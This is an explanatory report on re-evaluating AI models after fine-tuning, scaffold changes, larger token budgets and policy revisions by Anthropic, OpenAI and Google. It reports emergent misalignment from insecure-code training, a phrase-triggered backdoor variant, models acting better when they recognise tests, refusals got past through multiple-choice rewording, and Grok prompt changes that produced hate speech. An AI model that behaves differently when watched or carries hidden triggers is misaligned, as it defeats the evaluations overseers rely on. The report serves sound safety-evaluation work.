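Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with security flaws without mentioning them. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions that they had selected, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as claims that AI should rule over humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%. The effect was weaker in an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which gave misaligned answers to the selected questions about 5% of the time.

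The researchers also trained comparison models to find out what caused this. Training on secure code didn't have the effect, nor did training on the same flawed code when the user had requested it for a computer security class. The effect therefore depended on the assistant slipping flawed code to a user who hadn't asked for it.

Another comparison model, trained to comply with harmful requests, accepted far more of them but rarely gave misaligned answers to the open questions. The insecure-code model gave misaligned answers more often but still refused most harmful requests, so a light check that covered only refusals would probably have passed it. The researchers also trained a version that misbehaved only when the prompt contained a particular phrase. Even a check with the right questions would miss this problem unless the testers happened to use the phrase.

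*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that other groups have since reproduced the main result across several model families, sizes and training methods. The result appears even with rank-1 LoRA, the lowest rank possible. The kind of misbehaviour depends on the training data. Models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on incorrect advice tend to make directly harmful recommendations. A developer therefore can't rely on one standard set of questions to catch every case.

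Researchers disagree about why narrow training spreads in this way. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes that training on insecure code wears away the model's earlier safety training. It looks for evidence by comparing a Qwen coding model before safety training, after it, and after training on insecure code. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes another explanation from 2025, in which various kinds of bad training data push models towards a shared internal pattern of general misalignment. On this account, being generally bad is a simpler and more stable solution for training to find than being bad only at code.

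These explanations suggest different checks. If safety training wears away, a developer should look for a return to the model's earlier behaviour. If there is a shared pattern, a developer might be able to watch for it inside the model and get an early warning. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out that the evidence for each explanation comes from different data, models and training methods, so nobody can properly test one against another. Its benchmark could help. It measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour before and after fine-tuning, pairs each harmful dataset with a matching harmless one, and also reports capability, coherence and refusals. The harmless datasets seem especially useful because they separate the effects of the bad data from those of fine-tuning in general.

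Few companies would knowingly train a product on insecure code, but flawed examples can easily get into a large dataset. Ordinary training can also change how a model tends to behave. In April 2025, for example, an update to GPT-4o made the model overly flattering and agreeable.

### How training affects the test itself

Comparing two versions of a model works only if both respond to the test in the same way. The single-letter answers to safety questions show one way this can fail. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always measuring whether answers are coherent, and suggest rewriting safety questions in the format the model now uses. Rewriting the questions can also reveal real weaknesses, since they note that other researchers have got past refusals by turning harmful requests into multiple-choice questions.

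A more serious problem arises if a model learns to recognise tests. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published a study of training against covert behaviour, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. In one experimental training run, signs in the model's written reasoning that it knew it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. This measure would have missed any case in which the model recognised a test without writing that down.

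This matters because awareness of a test can change the result. In the same study, models took fewer covert actions when the researchers made them more aware of being tested, and more when the researchers made them less aware. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test and in 2% when it does. If it suspects a test 2% of the time, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 9.8%. If training raises that share to 20.6%, they will measure 8.4%, even though the model's behaviour in real use hasn't changed. Anthropic had a similar problem with Mythos 5.2.

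A developer can partly correct for this by counting signs of awareness in both the baseline and the new version. If the count rises, a better propensity score is weaker evidence of better behaviour, and the developer needs more realistic tests or evidence from actual use.

### Distillation and quantization

Distillation uses a "teacher" model to train a separate "student" model. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate from published examples that this may take only about a tenth of the computation needed to train a comparable model from scratch. The teacher's evaluation can suggest which capabilities to look for in the student, but it can't show that the student refuses the same requests, since the student may have seen few examples of refusing. A distilled model therefore needs its own safeguard and propensity tests, even if it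 took little computation to train and its developer is confident that it is less capable than the teacher.

Quantization only rounds a model's existing weights. Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling is available both with 16 bits per weight, which requires at least two terabytes of GPU memory, and in a 4-bit format, which requires about 600 gigabytes. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so the smaller version is heavily rounded, though developers reduce the error by scaling the weights in small groups. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives one set of safety results without separating the two formats. Many users will choose the smaller version because it needs less hardware. The two versions may well behave almost identically, and running the same automated tests on both would be an inexpensive way to check.

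### Why the size of the training run is a poor guide

Developers would save work if they could skip the tests after only a little training. Pistillo and Villalobos report that fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the computation of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They propose that regulators ignore fine-tuning below 15% when they add up a model's total training computation. European guidance applies a related compute test to modified models.

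The 15% figure comes from the observation that a model's average prediction error falls slowly and fairly predictably as training computation grows. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that random variation in this error is about 1%, so an improvement has to reach about 2% before anyone can be confident it is real. According to the formula they use, cutting the error by 2% requires multiplying the computation by 0.98 to the power of −1/0.15, or about 1.144. They round this 14.4% increase up to 15%.

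The calculation is reasonable for general ability, but it assumes that extra training has the same effect as more of the original training. Fine-tuning usually concentrates on one kind of data, so it may change one skill a lot while barely affecting an average over all kinds of text. The average also doesn't measure refusals or propensities. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge in a footnote that some fine-tuning methods have greatly improved performance with only 0.1% to 1% of the original computation.

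The effect of fine-tuning seems to depend mostly on what the new data teach, what the earlier training left out, and how firmly the existing refusals were in place, none of which is measured by the amount of computation. Fifty training steps restored a missing capability in the biology model, and 6,000 examples of insecure code changed GPT-4o's answers to questions about other subjects. OpenAI's cybersecurity training used far more resources but barely changed the score. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments, more training often undid damage that less training had caused.

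### Which tests a fine-tuned model needs

A developer should retest refusals after any change to the weights, even if the training data look harmless. It should use at least two sets of harmful requests and two ways of judging the answers, check that the answers make sense, and test the version it intends to release. Filters that run outside the model don't change when the weights do, but a developer that relies on them still needs to confirm that they catch harmful answers written in the new model's style.

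Propensity tests should include open questions far from the training subject, because that is where emergent misalignment appeared. The developer should also run the same questions on the baseline and count signs of evaluation awareness in both models' answers. A passing score on refusals can't replace these tests, as the insecure-code model shows.

How much capability testing a fine-tuned model needs depends on the subject of the training. After training a model to write in a company's house style, a developer can probably rely on a short automated check for unexpected gains. Training in biology, cybersecurity or general problem-solving, or training that could restore knowledge the original developer removed, requires new tests in the relevant dangerous fields, with strong elicitation and a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

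A company that lets customers fine-tune its model can't run all these tests on every variant. Before it opens the service, it can fine-tune the model in the most dangerous ways it can think of. It can then monitor what customers do and withdraw access if necessary. A company that publishes the weights can't monitor users or withdraw access. As the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes, a later fix reaches only the users who choose to install it, so any worst-case fine-tuning study has to come before the release.

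## How prompts, tools, scaffolding and inference compute change results

A model can also improve without any change to its weights. Its developer or a customer can show it solved examples, ask it to reason in writing, connect it to tools or let it work for longer. Much of this is cheap to set up. Some of these methods have raised test scores by more than a new generation of models did, while others, including some elaborate ones, have produced no detectable improvement.

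### Converting improvements into training compute

Ten-point gains on a maths test and a coding test may represent very different amounts of progress. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit for comparing them, called compute-equivalent gain. A technique's compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement without the technique.

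To calculate a technique's compute-equivalent gain, researchers take a model trained with an amount of computation *C* and measure its score with and without the technique. They then estimate *C′*, the training computation that a model would need to match the higher score without the technique. The gain is *C′*/*C*.

In chain-of-thought prompting, for example, the prompt includes a few problems with the reasoning written out, and the model's answers follow the same pattern. Google trained versions of its PaLM model with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters on the same amount of text. Training compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the larger version took about 8.7 times as much (540/62). On two sets of maths problems, chain-of-thought prompting improved the smaller version's results by more than switching to the larger version did. The compute-equivalent gain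 was therefore at least 8.7, which Davidson and colleagues round to 9.

Most of the techniques in their survey had gains above 5, and some above 20, though several of those involve fine-tuning. The table lists three that don't change the model's weights.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt (GPT-3) | About 2 on some tests, over 26 on another | 5 to 50 times as much |
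| Chain of thought (PaLM) | About 9 on two sets of maths problems, over 67 on a letter puzzle, less on many other tests | Up to 10 times as much |
| An agent that searches through possible actions (GPT-3.5) | Over 10 on a coding test | About 80 times as much |

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's papers and aren't highly confident in any single estimate. They found smaller gains from chain of thought in models newer than PaLM. Developers now train many models to reason at length before answering, so part of that gain is already in the baseline. The measure also doesn't work when a technique lets a model do something it couldn't do at all before, such as operate laboratory equipment, because there is no earlier performance to compare with.

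These estimates are rough, but they are still a problem for safety margins expressed in training computation. Anthropic's first policy included a buffer for a sixfold increase in scale, and on those maths problems, changing the prompt had the same effect as an even larger increase.

### One model under two scaffolds

Changing the scaffold can greatly change a current model's score. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. The benchmark is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

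The two harnesses differ in what the model can remember. With the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, and it shortens long conversations by replacing earlier parts with a summary (compaction). ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

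| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels. The gap between the Standard harness and the adapter is 35.9 points when both run at "max" effort and 80.5 points when both run at "low". The effect of reasoning effort depends on the scaffold. Across effort levels, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness but stayed within about three points with the adapter. A developer who tested the effort setting only with the adapter might have concluded that it hardly mattered. The adapter also cost less at every effort level, at about $17,000 to $23,000 per run compared with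 $26,000 to $50,000 for the Standard harness.

ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the comparable one because it tests every company's models through the same minimal interface. The adapter score measures how well a model does with the features its own developer built for managing long tasks. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, with labels. The adapter score is probably more relevant to a safety evaluation, since OpenAI uses the same features in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming assistant.

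OpenAI had already argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness understated its models' performance. Under that harness, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost its private reasoning after every move and had to work out the game afresh. It also lost the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much output. OpenAI ran this test and had an obvious interest in the result, but ARC Prize's later figures for Astra support the claim that the harness understated performance.

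### Comparing scores across scaffolds

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives Astra's 99.9% score. Many reports, including TNW's own, compared this with the 7.8% that Sol scored with the Standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That is a gap of 92.1 points, but the gap is 54.9 points when both models use the Standard harness. The other 37.2 points come from giving Astra a better scaffold and a different effort setting.

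Even that split is approximate, because a scaffold can help one model more than another. Sol gained 25 points from similar settings, though on a different set of games. Measuring how much of an improvement comes from the model requires running both models under both scaffolds.

An old score can mislead in the same way when only the scaffold changes. Astra's best score was 37.2 points higher with the adapter, nearly twice the 20-point safety margin in the earlier example. A developer that had tested only with the Standard harness would therefore need new capability tests before shipping the same weights with the adapter.

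### When a more elaborate scaffold helps

Astra's jump is unusually large. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models under three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning. The simplest scaffold, ReAct, is a loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. Another makes the model write a plan before it starts. The most elaborate divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, all played by the same model.

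On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 percentage points between its best and worst scaffolds, while GPT-5.5's differed by only 6. Among Anthropic's models, the most capable one gained most from the structured scaffolds on these tasks, contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. A developer therefore can't assume that the choice of scaffold will matter less as models improve.

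The 28-point gap excludes runs affected by a software fault, and it shrinks to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The ReAct scaffold also had a different web tool, so part of the gap may come from the tool rather than from how the scaffold organised the work. Starace ran every model with its reasoning mode off, so the elaborate scaffolds may have supplied planning that the models would otherwise have done themselves.

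METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's own simple scaffolds with two commercial products and found no such benefit. It estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex. Triframe is a METR scaffold in which copies of the model propose and rate possible actions.

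To see whether the differences could be due to chance, METR resampled its results many times. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so the two were about even. Codex beat METR's own Triframe scaffold in only 14.5%, but that difference was not statistically significant.

One likely reason is that companies design these products for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply. In several runs of a task that limited the number of queries, Opus in Claude Code used most of them in an automated script without printing the results. METR thinks small changes to the prompts might have helped moderately, so its result doesn't rule out a better scaffold.

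A scaffold can also change how much text a model processes without changing its success rate much. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that the choice of scaffold changed the amount of text processed per solved task by a factor of up to 40. Success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance.

Newer versions of a scaffold aren't reliably better. *Don't Blame the LLM* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a study that ran one model under 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a programming scaffold. The model solved between 23% and 39% of the tasks, depending on the release, with no significant upward trend. The study used only 50 tasks, so some of this variation is probably chance. But a developer who tested one release and skipped the next few could easily miss a real improvement or decline.

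The effect of changing a scaffold probably depends most on whether the old one was limiting the model. The Standard harness withheld Astra's earlier reasoning, which Astra needed to learn a game over many moves. METR's simple loops may already have given Opus and GPT-5 most of what they needed, leaving less for a commercial product to add.

### Longer runs and repeated attempts

To keep tests affordable, evaluators usually cap how many tokens, or fragments of text, a model may process during a task. Until recently the cap made little difference, because models tended to get stuck long before they reached it. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from the work of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) with the security company Irregular, reports that recent models can make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget on cybersecurity tasks. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks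 only after the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

Success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase in budget is about 4.6 doublings, each adding about 5.4 points. If the pattern continued, gaining another 25 points would require a total budget of 1.25 billion tokens.

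Attackers could afford the budgets that AISI tested. A run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Evaluators pay more in total because they have to run many tasks several times each.

A larger token budget also lengthens the tasks a model appears able to complete. AISI's *More compute, more capability* uses a stricter time horizon, the length of cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, this rose from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had earlier estimated that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months as new models came out. A sevenfold increase is about 2.8 doublings, so by that estimate the larger budget raised the horizon as much as around 13 months of new models would.

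AISI knows that its usual limit of 2.5 million tokens is low. It keeps the limit and a simple scaffold because, without the limit, recent models succeed too often on its tasks for it to calculate a horizon. The limit also lets AISI compare models over time. ARC Prize uses its Standard harness for a similar reason. Both setups are good for comparing models but give a poor estimate of the most that one model can do.

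A user can make many short runs instead of one long one. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. The true figure may be lower because real attempts are rarely independent, as a model often fails for the same reason each time.

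The user also has to recognise a successful attempt. An attacker knows when a program has broken into a computer, but a novice with 20 laboratory protocols can't easily tell which one would work. Davidson and colleagues describe a partial solution for maths, in which a second model rates 100 answers and submits the best. The method gave a compute-equivalent gain of over 26, at about 200 times the usual cost per answer.

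Extra computation doesn't always help. AISI found the largest gains where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its normal budget. METR raised Opus 4.5's limit in Claude Code from 8 million tokens to 32 million, and the model's time horizon barely changed.

That seems to conflict with AISI's finding that raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million improved scores on software tasks by about 25%. But METR started from 8 million tokens, so its model may already have had most of the benefit. A budget that is ample for one model and set of tasks can be too small for others. Evaluators can check by plotting the score against the budget to see whether the score is still rising at the largest budget tested.

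### How instructions changed Grok's behaviour

Prompts and scaffolds also affect propensities. The best-known cases involve Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt on 14 May that instructed it to give a particular response on a political topic.

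xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but someone had got round it. The company promised further checks, a team to monitor Grok's answers day and night, and publication of its system prompts. It had also blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident that February, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025).

In July Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI described an authorised update with an unintended effect. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes the company as saying that it updated code "upstream" of the bot on 7 July, which brought old instructions back into use for 16 hours. xAI called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", in a statement copied on the web page *Groks instructies*.

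xAI looked for the responsible lines through ablation, which means removing parts of a system to see which ones cause an effect. On his blog, the software developer Willison (2025) quotes the three lines that xAI identified. Grok was told not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and to "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging".

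According to xAI, the lines led Grok to put engaging the user ahead of its core values and to reinforce hate speech already in a thread, even though the last two look harmless. A test of polite, separate questions would probably have missed this because it would have given Grok no hostile thread to imitate.

These explanations come from xAI, which had an interest in blaming a few lines of text instead of the model. Outsiders couldn't easily check the explanations. Willison points out that the line about political correctness doesn't appear in the prompt history xAI had published. So the public hadn't seen all the instructions Grok was following in July, even though xAI had promised in May to publish its prompts.

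Later that month, xAI dealt with another problem, which began with Grok 4's search tool. Willison records that when users asked the model for its surname, it searched the web and found jokes about "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said. xAI changed the prompts again. The surname problem shows that a model with a search tool can behave differently just because the web has changed.

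Most scaffold changes probably have much milder effects on behaviour. Starace cites a 2026 study by Gringras that tested six models in four configurations and found that scaffolds had little effect on measured safety when the question format stayed the same. The Grok cases don't contradict this, since the content of the instructions changed in those cases. A developer who rewrites a prompt should probably worry more about behaviour than one who only reorganises the steps of a task.

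### Improvement without a release

How a developer finds out about these changes depends on who makes them. If the developer ships a new prompt, tool or scaffold, it knows the date and can run a check beforehand. But such changes can be very frequent. Vaughan counts 518 releases of the Codex command-line tool in 293 days, or nearly two a day. A company could not run a month-long evaluation for each release, but it could run an automated one. The July update to Grok's code shows why even a change that nobody thinks of as a change to the model needs an evaluation of this kind.

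People other than a model's developer may build its scaffold. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses SWE-bench, a software engineering test, to compare models in a minimal scaffold with the best agents that outside developers had built around them. In late 2024 the outside scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40%. Historically, even the strongest new model in a minimal scaffold didn't match the best agent built on the previous generation. Someone using an older model in a good scaffold could therefore get better results than the developer measured for a newer model in a basic one.

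AISI has since seen signs that the gap is closing. It can't tell whether scaffolds now matter less, whether the benchmark has become too easy, or whether outside developers haven't caught up with the newest models.

A technique can also become common after a model's release, so that ordinary users get results that once took unusual skill or money. OpenAI's July post about ARC-AGI-3 recommended that customers retain reasoning and turn on compaction. Anyone using GPT-5.6 Sol with the old settings could follow that advice the same day and get better results from an unchanged model. Falling prices have a similar effect because more people can afford large token budgets.

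Outsiders can improve the scaffold, or users can adopt a better technique, without the developer releasing anything, so a rule that requires tests before each release will not trigger a new test. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that policies typically call for evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. Repeating evaluations at a fixed interval, such as Anthropic's six months, would eventually detect such gains, though perhaps months after attackers had found them.

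Davidson and colleagues suggest allowing for such gains with a "safety buffer", or safety margin. A developer also needs to keep checking that its margin is large enough. It can watch for better public scaffolds and use them to rerun the old capability tests on the same weights with larger budgets. If the score rises by more than the margin, the earlier conclusion no longer holds, even though the developer has not changed the model.

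## What developers' policies say about when to evaluate again

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have published policies on severe risks that say when to evaluate a model again. Depending on the policy, the trigger is growth in training computation, the passing of time, a rise in measured capability, or a judgement that the risk has changed. Anthropic has used all four at some point.

### Anthropic's fourfold rule

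Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for new tests whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold or three months had passed. Effective compute is a measure of progress that counts better algorithms as if they were extra training computation. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold threshold but lengthened the interval to six months, and the rule stayed the same through version 2.2.

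In that version, Anthropic first ran a lighter preliminary assessment, which compared the new model with the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment (its name for a full evaluation). If the new model was "notably more capable", Anthropic then ran a comprehensive assessment. Otherwise no further testing was necessary, though the Responsible Scaling Officer could still order a comprehensive assessment.

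"Notably more capable" meant at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, which Anthropic planned to work out from test results. Suppose the baseline model scores 40% on a set of coding and science tests, and past models show that each doubling of training compute adds 6 points. A fourfold increase is two doublings, or 12 points, so a new model would need a comprehensive assessment if it scored at least 52%. A model that scored 50% would have improved by 10/6 doublings, a factor of 2^(10/6), or about 3.2. It would fall short of the threshold however much compute Anthropic actually used to train it.

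The method is close to the compute-equivalent gain that Davidson and colleagues use for single techniques, and it has similar weaknesses. Anthropic described the measurement as an open research question and said it might replace the metric. Small errors in the score also become large errors in the multiple. One model's score on Anthropic's virology image test changed by four points when the company updated the test software. In the example above, a four-point change would alter the estimate by a factor of about 1.6.

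Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, the long first stage of training on a very large body of data. It had no comparable measure for later improvements, so it counted months. A comprehensive assessment was due once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods, including better prompting and agent scaffolds, had accumulated. The six-month rule therefore covered gains from outside the company as well as Anthropic's own updates.

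Some safeguard checks ran on separate schedules. For models under its basic set of protections, Anthropic filtered customers' fine-tuning data and ran automated tests to see whether the fine-tuned model had become less harmless. It turned these tools off only in a few cases it considered extremely low risk. The company also had to review and re-approve its stronger safeguards at least once a year.

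### How much change the rule allowed

Anthropic's estimates of progress give a rough idea of how often each part of the rule would have applied. In a footnote to version 2.2, written to define a different threshold, Anthropic estimated that training compute for leading models grows by a factor of 4.2 a year and that better algorithms add a factor of 2.8, for a combined factor of 11.8. At that pace, effective compute takes a little under seven months to grow fourfold, so the six-month limit would usually have been reached slightly earlier. Under the original three-month limit, the compute rule would rarely have mattered except after an unusually large jump.

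The same footnote gives an informal estimate that improvements after pretraining are worth a factor of 3 a year, or about 1.3 in three months and 1.7 in six. A model could have almost four times the effective compute and almost a full interval of later improvements without reaching either limit. The table shows the product of these two factors.

| Interval | Growth in effective compute | Later improvements at the average rate | Largest combined change without a new full evaluation |
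|---|---|---|---|
| Three months (2023) | Just under 4 | 1.3 | About 5.3 times |
| Six months (2024 to early 2026) | Just under 4 | 1.7 | About 6.9 times |

Under the 2023 policy, this combined change would have fitted within the sixfold buffer that Anthropic then required as a safety margin. With a six-month interval it would have exceeded that buffer, but Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in the same revision. These figures assume steady progress, but progress is often uneven. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 5, so adopting one of them on a relevant task could exceed the whole allowance in a day.

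### Why Anthropic lengthened the interval

Anthropic found that testing every three months led its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods. After one round of evaluations finished three days late, it presented its longer interval between rounds as a way to avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation.

The reason is convincing for full evaluations. If each takes about a month, running one every three months takes a third of the year's working time, while running one every six months takes a sixth. A weak evaluation can also do more harm than a late one, because every later light check relies on its conclusion.

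But Anthropic, which had just missed its own deadline, also benefited from relaxing it. It could have addressed the problem differently, by running full evaluations every six months and light checks on a fixed schedule in between. Version 2.2 provided for a preliminary assessment only "as needed", with no set interval, so the policy allowed a model to go the full six months without any test if nobody thought to check it.

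### Risk Reports since February 2026

Version 3.0 replaced the fourfold rule with Risk Reports, which cover all of Anthropic's public models together and describe their dangers and the measures against those dangers. Under version 3.4, in force from 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a report every three to six months. Each report covers the models on sale on its coverage date, which can be up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic may group similar models in a report if it justifies the grouping.

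Internal models, which a company uses itself but doesn't sell, are included if they could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, this covers any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The 2023 rule had nothing as specific about internal models.

Version 2.2 referred simply to new and existing models.

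Between reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. If it judges that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, it has 30 days from that judgement to publish an analysis. The policy gives no numerical threshold for "significantly".

The earlier public analysis can be a system card, though Anthropic says it aims to make Risk Reports more thorough than system cards. A new model can therefore go without a separate analysis because it resembles one that received only the less thorough kind. In February 2026, the company was using a fixed baseline. It had promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

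The scheduled reports only loosely limit how long this can go on. If reports come out six months apart, a model released just after one coverage date could go about seven months without a Risk Report, though it would have a system card in the meantime. Anthropic introduced the coverage date in version 3.4 so that its staff wouldn't have to add very recent developments at short notice. It gave much the same reason for the longer interval in 2024.

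Version 3.4 also requires Anthropic to either keep its safeguards as the last report described them or track noteworthy changes and report them, usually in the next report. Anthropic should also try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. It could meet this requirement by arguing that a new filter is as good as the old one, without repeating the attacks it used to test the old one.

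### OpenAI's test for updated models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold whose risks an existing Safeguards Report doesn't address. A Safeguards Report describes a model's protections and the evidence that they work. If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides. The framework doesn't set a compute multiple or a fixed interval for evaluating again.

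OpenAI's policy covers every frontier model the company plans to release, and any agent that substantially advances what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's staff use it. It also covers changes to an existing model that make its earlier reports "no longer reasonably applicable". OpenAI's examples include adding significant new features, opening fine-tuning and releasing weights. The policy covers incremental updates and distilled models if they show unexpectedly large increases in capability.

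OpenAI therefore has to run its automated tests on an incremental update only if the update's capabilities have increased enough, which the company can't know without some kind of test. The framework doesn't specify one for updates that OpenAI assumes are minor. In practice, developers run general benchmarks on almost any new version to see whether it is better. Those would probably reveal a large overall improvement but could easily miss a narrow gain, such as one in virology.

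A footnote covers models that OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes from one it has found to be below High, the lower of its two thresholds. OpenAI says these will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly. The footnote is about safety measures, not tests, but a company that expects to need no new measures has less reason to test.

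The presumption is reasonable for many such models. If a model can't give serious help with a biological weapon, losing some of its refusals in fine-tuning wouldn't create a severe risk of that harm. OpenAI also tried worst-case fine-tuning on gpt-oss-120b, and the model still didn't reach High. The presumption is much weaker for a model whose developer removed dangerous material from its training data, as the case of Evo2-7B shows.

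The footnote also covers a smaller share of OpenAI's models than it did in April 2025, because it excludes variants of models at High or above and OpenAI has since found that Astra reaches the higher threshold in cybersecurity. A variant of Astra relies on refusals and filters to prevent harm, so a small change to them could matter a great deal even if capability stays the same. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026.

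### Light-touch evaluations

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It says OpenAI "may from time to time" run "lighter-touch model evaluations" to find out whether a model needs more safeguards or an updated Model Report, the document that records the model's risk assessment. OpenAI might, for example, do this when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed.

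This allows OpenAI to run a light check but doesn't commit it to one. OpenAI doesn't specify the tests, the pass marks or a deadline. The duty to update the Model Report is firmer. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI completes a risk assessment and updates the report as appropriate when it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting a model's risks has been materially undermined. Its examples are a material change in capability through further training, riskier uses or connections to OpenAI's other systems, and a serious incident.

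OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice, or if a more capable model is due in less than a month. OpenAI's major releases in 2026 came about 23 days apart on average. A company releasing models at that rate could often use the last exception, though it wouldn't always have applied to OpenAI, because many of those releases weren't more capable than its existing flagship. An older model may stay on sale after its successor arrives, and people may keep building better scaffolds for it.

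When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it records its reasons, including foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold. This is one of the most useful provisions, though it gets only a single clause. For instance, if OpenAI accepts the risks because the model can't run code for hours without supervision, it can list that condition in the record. An engineer who later adds a tool that lets the model do so can check the change against that condition, which is easier than deciding whether a change is "material" in general.

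### Google's two-part test

Google assesses a new frontier model against its capability thresholds before the first external release, except for some low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. For later versions, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires another full assessment only if the new version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and if Google believes that this could materially undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks.

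Google runs a "material capability change assessment" on various versions of a model after a round of post-training to check for an increase in capability. It compares each version with the last one that had a full assessment, looking at the model's origin, size, types of input and output, and scores on general benchmarks. Google may then run lightweight versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities to decide whether an increase matters.

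The order of these steps is a weakness because specialised training could improve one dangerous skill without materially raising scores on the general benchmarks. Under this procedure, Google would then have no reason to run the dangerous-capability tests, which are the most likely to detect the change. Running a few of those tests on every version would avoid the problem and should take only modest extra work, since they are partly automated.

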